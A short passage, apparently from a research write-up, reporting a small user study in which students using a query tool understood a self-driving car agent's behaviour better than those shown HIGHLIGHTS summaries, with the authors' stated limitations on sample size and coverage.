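The query group improved, while the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users dropped the correct explanation for one that was only partly right, and several complained that they couldn't choose clips to test their ideas. A typical student in the query group searched for the suspected cause, then for similar situations without it, and compared what the car did in each.

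Amitai and colleagues point out that thirteen people are too few for a statistical comparison. The groups also started from different scores, so some of the change may be chance. The system can only show situations that occurred in the recordings, so a search that finds no crashes doesn't mean the car would avoid one in a new situation.
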